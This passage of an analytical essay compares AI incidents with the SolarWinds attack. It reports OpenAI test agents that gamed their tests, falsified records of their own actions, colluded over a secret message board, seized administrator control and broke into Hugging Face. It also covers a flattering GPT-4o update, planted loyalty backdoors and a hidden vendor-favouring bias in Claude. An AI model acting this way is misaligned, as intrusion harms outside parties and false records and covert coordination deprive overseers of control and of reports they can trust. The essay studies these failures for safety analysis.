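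METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which has a commercial version, also took part.

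#### What OpenAI noticed

- 12 May: an agent left the first message asking other agents for help.
- Late May: an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet.
- 27 June: a security alert led staff to the message board. They decided that they did not need to stop the test.
- 5 July: staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the shared service. OpenAI took it offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed two days later.
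- 11 to 13 July: agents broke into Hugging Face.
- 19 July: another alert led to a wider investigation, and the next day OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in.

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. As in the SolarWinds case, a victim made the intrusion public before the supplier understood its own role.

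The early sightings also resemble those of 2020, except that this time one company had all of them. That was not enough to connect them, because the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or did not understand its importance.

#### Steps of a supply-chain attack

Agents twice interfered with software that other systems might have run. In one case, agents inside OpenAI replaced a trusted package in the shared service with their own version. A later request for the genuine package could have delivered theirs instead, but OpenAI found no evidence that any other system ran it. Of both developers' incidents, this one most resembles SUNSPOT, because the agents exploited trust in an existing source. However, the likely recipients were OpenAI's own test systems.

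At Hugging Face, agents proposed a change to a private code repository and triggered an automated process that ran some of their code. The proposal was closed before it entered any product. If it had gone further, the break-in could have become an attack through a vendor that many AI developers use. However, neither company's account suggests that the agents were trying to reach Hugging Face's customers.

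#### Why they did it

The agents were trying to pass their tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents had already got the secret answer by cheating but believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

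OpenAI attributed the incidents to the agents' habit of cheating for rewards, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorized communication, and tendency to adopt other agents' goals. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognized this would be unauthorized, but continued after another agent posted "GO". Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and credentials for the group. This was the closest the agents came in these incidents to pursuing a goal that nobody had assigned, though the group was still trying to pass the tests.

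#### What they concealed

The agents worked hard at tampering with the records of their own actions. They developed a way to appear to run one command while running another. METR found false output of this kind in about 7 percent of the roughly 1,300 records it examined, all of it small in scale.

The agents' false records were mostly meant for the scoring program. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary of the findings that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". One of the worst examples was a malicious code change with a misleading description. The intended audience is useful for judging motive, but false records would also mislead a person who read them later.

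METR's three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, looked mainly at one week of activity, and relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, though METR says that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions is missing.

#### Copies working together

The incident weakens the objection that copies of a model have no way to coordinate. These agents built their own channel and divided up work, with one agent handing out hundreds of assignments. In some cases, agents accepted failure on their own tasks to get information for the others.

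The agents had advantages that copies at separate customers would lack, because they shared an internal service and many had the same kind of problem. But they also got in one another's way, and some refused to take part or tried to stop the transfer of private data. Their messages gave investigators an unusually complete record, the kind the SVR had taken care not to leave.

OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In a later test, the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT made agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. A deployed model would therefore probably be less dangerous than the ones in the test, but OpenAI improved its monitor with knowledge of this incident, and the next incident may look different.

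### A faulty update for every ChatGPT user

An earlier incident at OpenAI showed how quickly a change to a hosted model can reach all its users. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The update unintentionally made the model flatter people and agree with them too readily, sometimes about harmful ideas.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company completed the release on Friday 25 April and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and was finished about four days after the release.

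The update had passed OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said the model seemed slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable measurements. Users then noticed the flattery because it appeared in ordinary conversations. They would not have noticed behaviour that appeared only for a few people, like the loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted.

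### Reach, concealment and purpose together

None of these cases meets all three conditions of the most worrying version of the argument from SolarWinds, in which a model has wide reach, stays hidden for a long time, and pursues a purpose of its own.

| Case | Reach | Concealment | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamerton and Roger's loyal models | None outside the experiment | Most audits failed | Planted by the researchers |
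| Claude Mythos 5 on PyPI | 15 systems that installed the package | No attempt to hide | The assigned exercise |
| OpenAI's agents | Hugging Face, OpenAI's own systems and a few outside accounts | Some false records; about ten weeks before OpenAI understood the activity | Passing the assigned tests |
| GPT-4o update | Every user of the model | None; OpenAI recognized the fault within days | None |

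A less dramatic example involves ordinary Claude models, which are widely used. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, Claude gave a lower probability in a test that the AI investment bubble would burst if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, Claude's developer, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. Claude did not disclose the bias. Nobody appears to have planted it, and a bias in one kind of answer is weak evidence that a model has a purpose. But it favours the vendor, and a customer who asked the question only once would have no way to notice it.

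The absence of a combined case is only moderately reassuring, because a well-hidden one would not be on record either. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are good evidence that the model is not reckless, like the ones in the hacking tests, but much weaker evidence that it is not biding its time as the SVR did.
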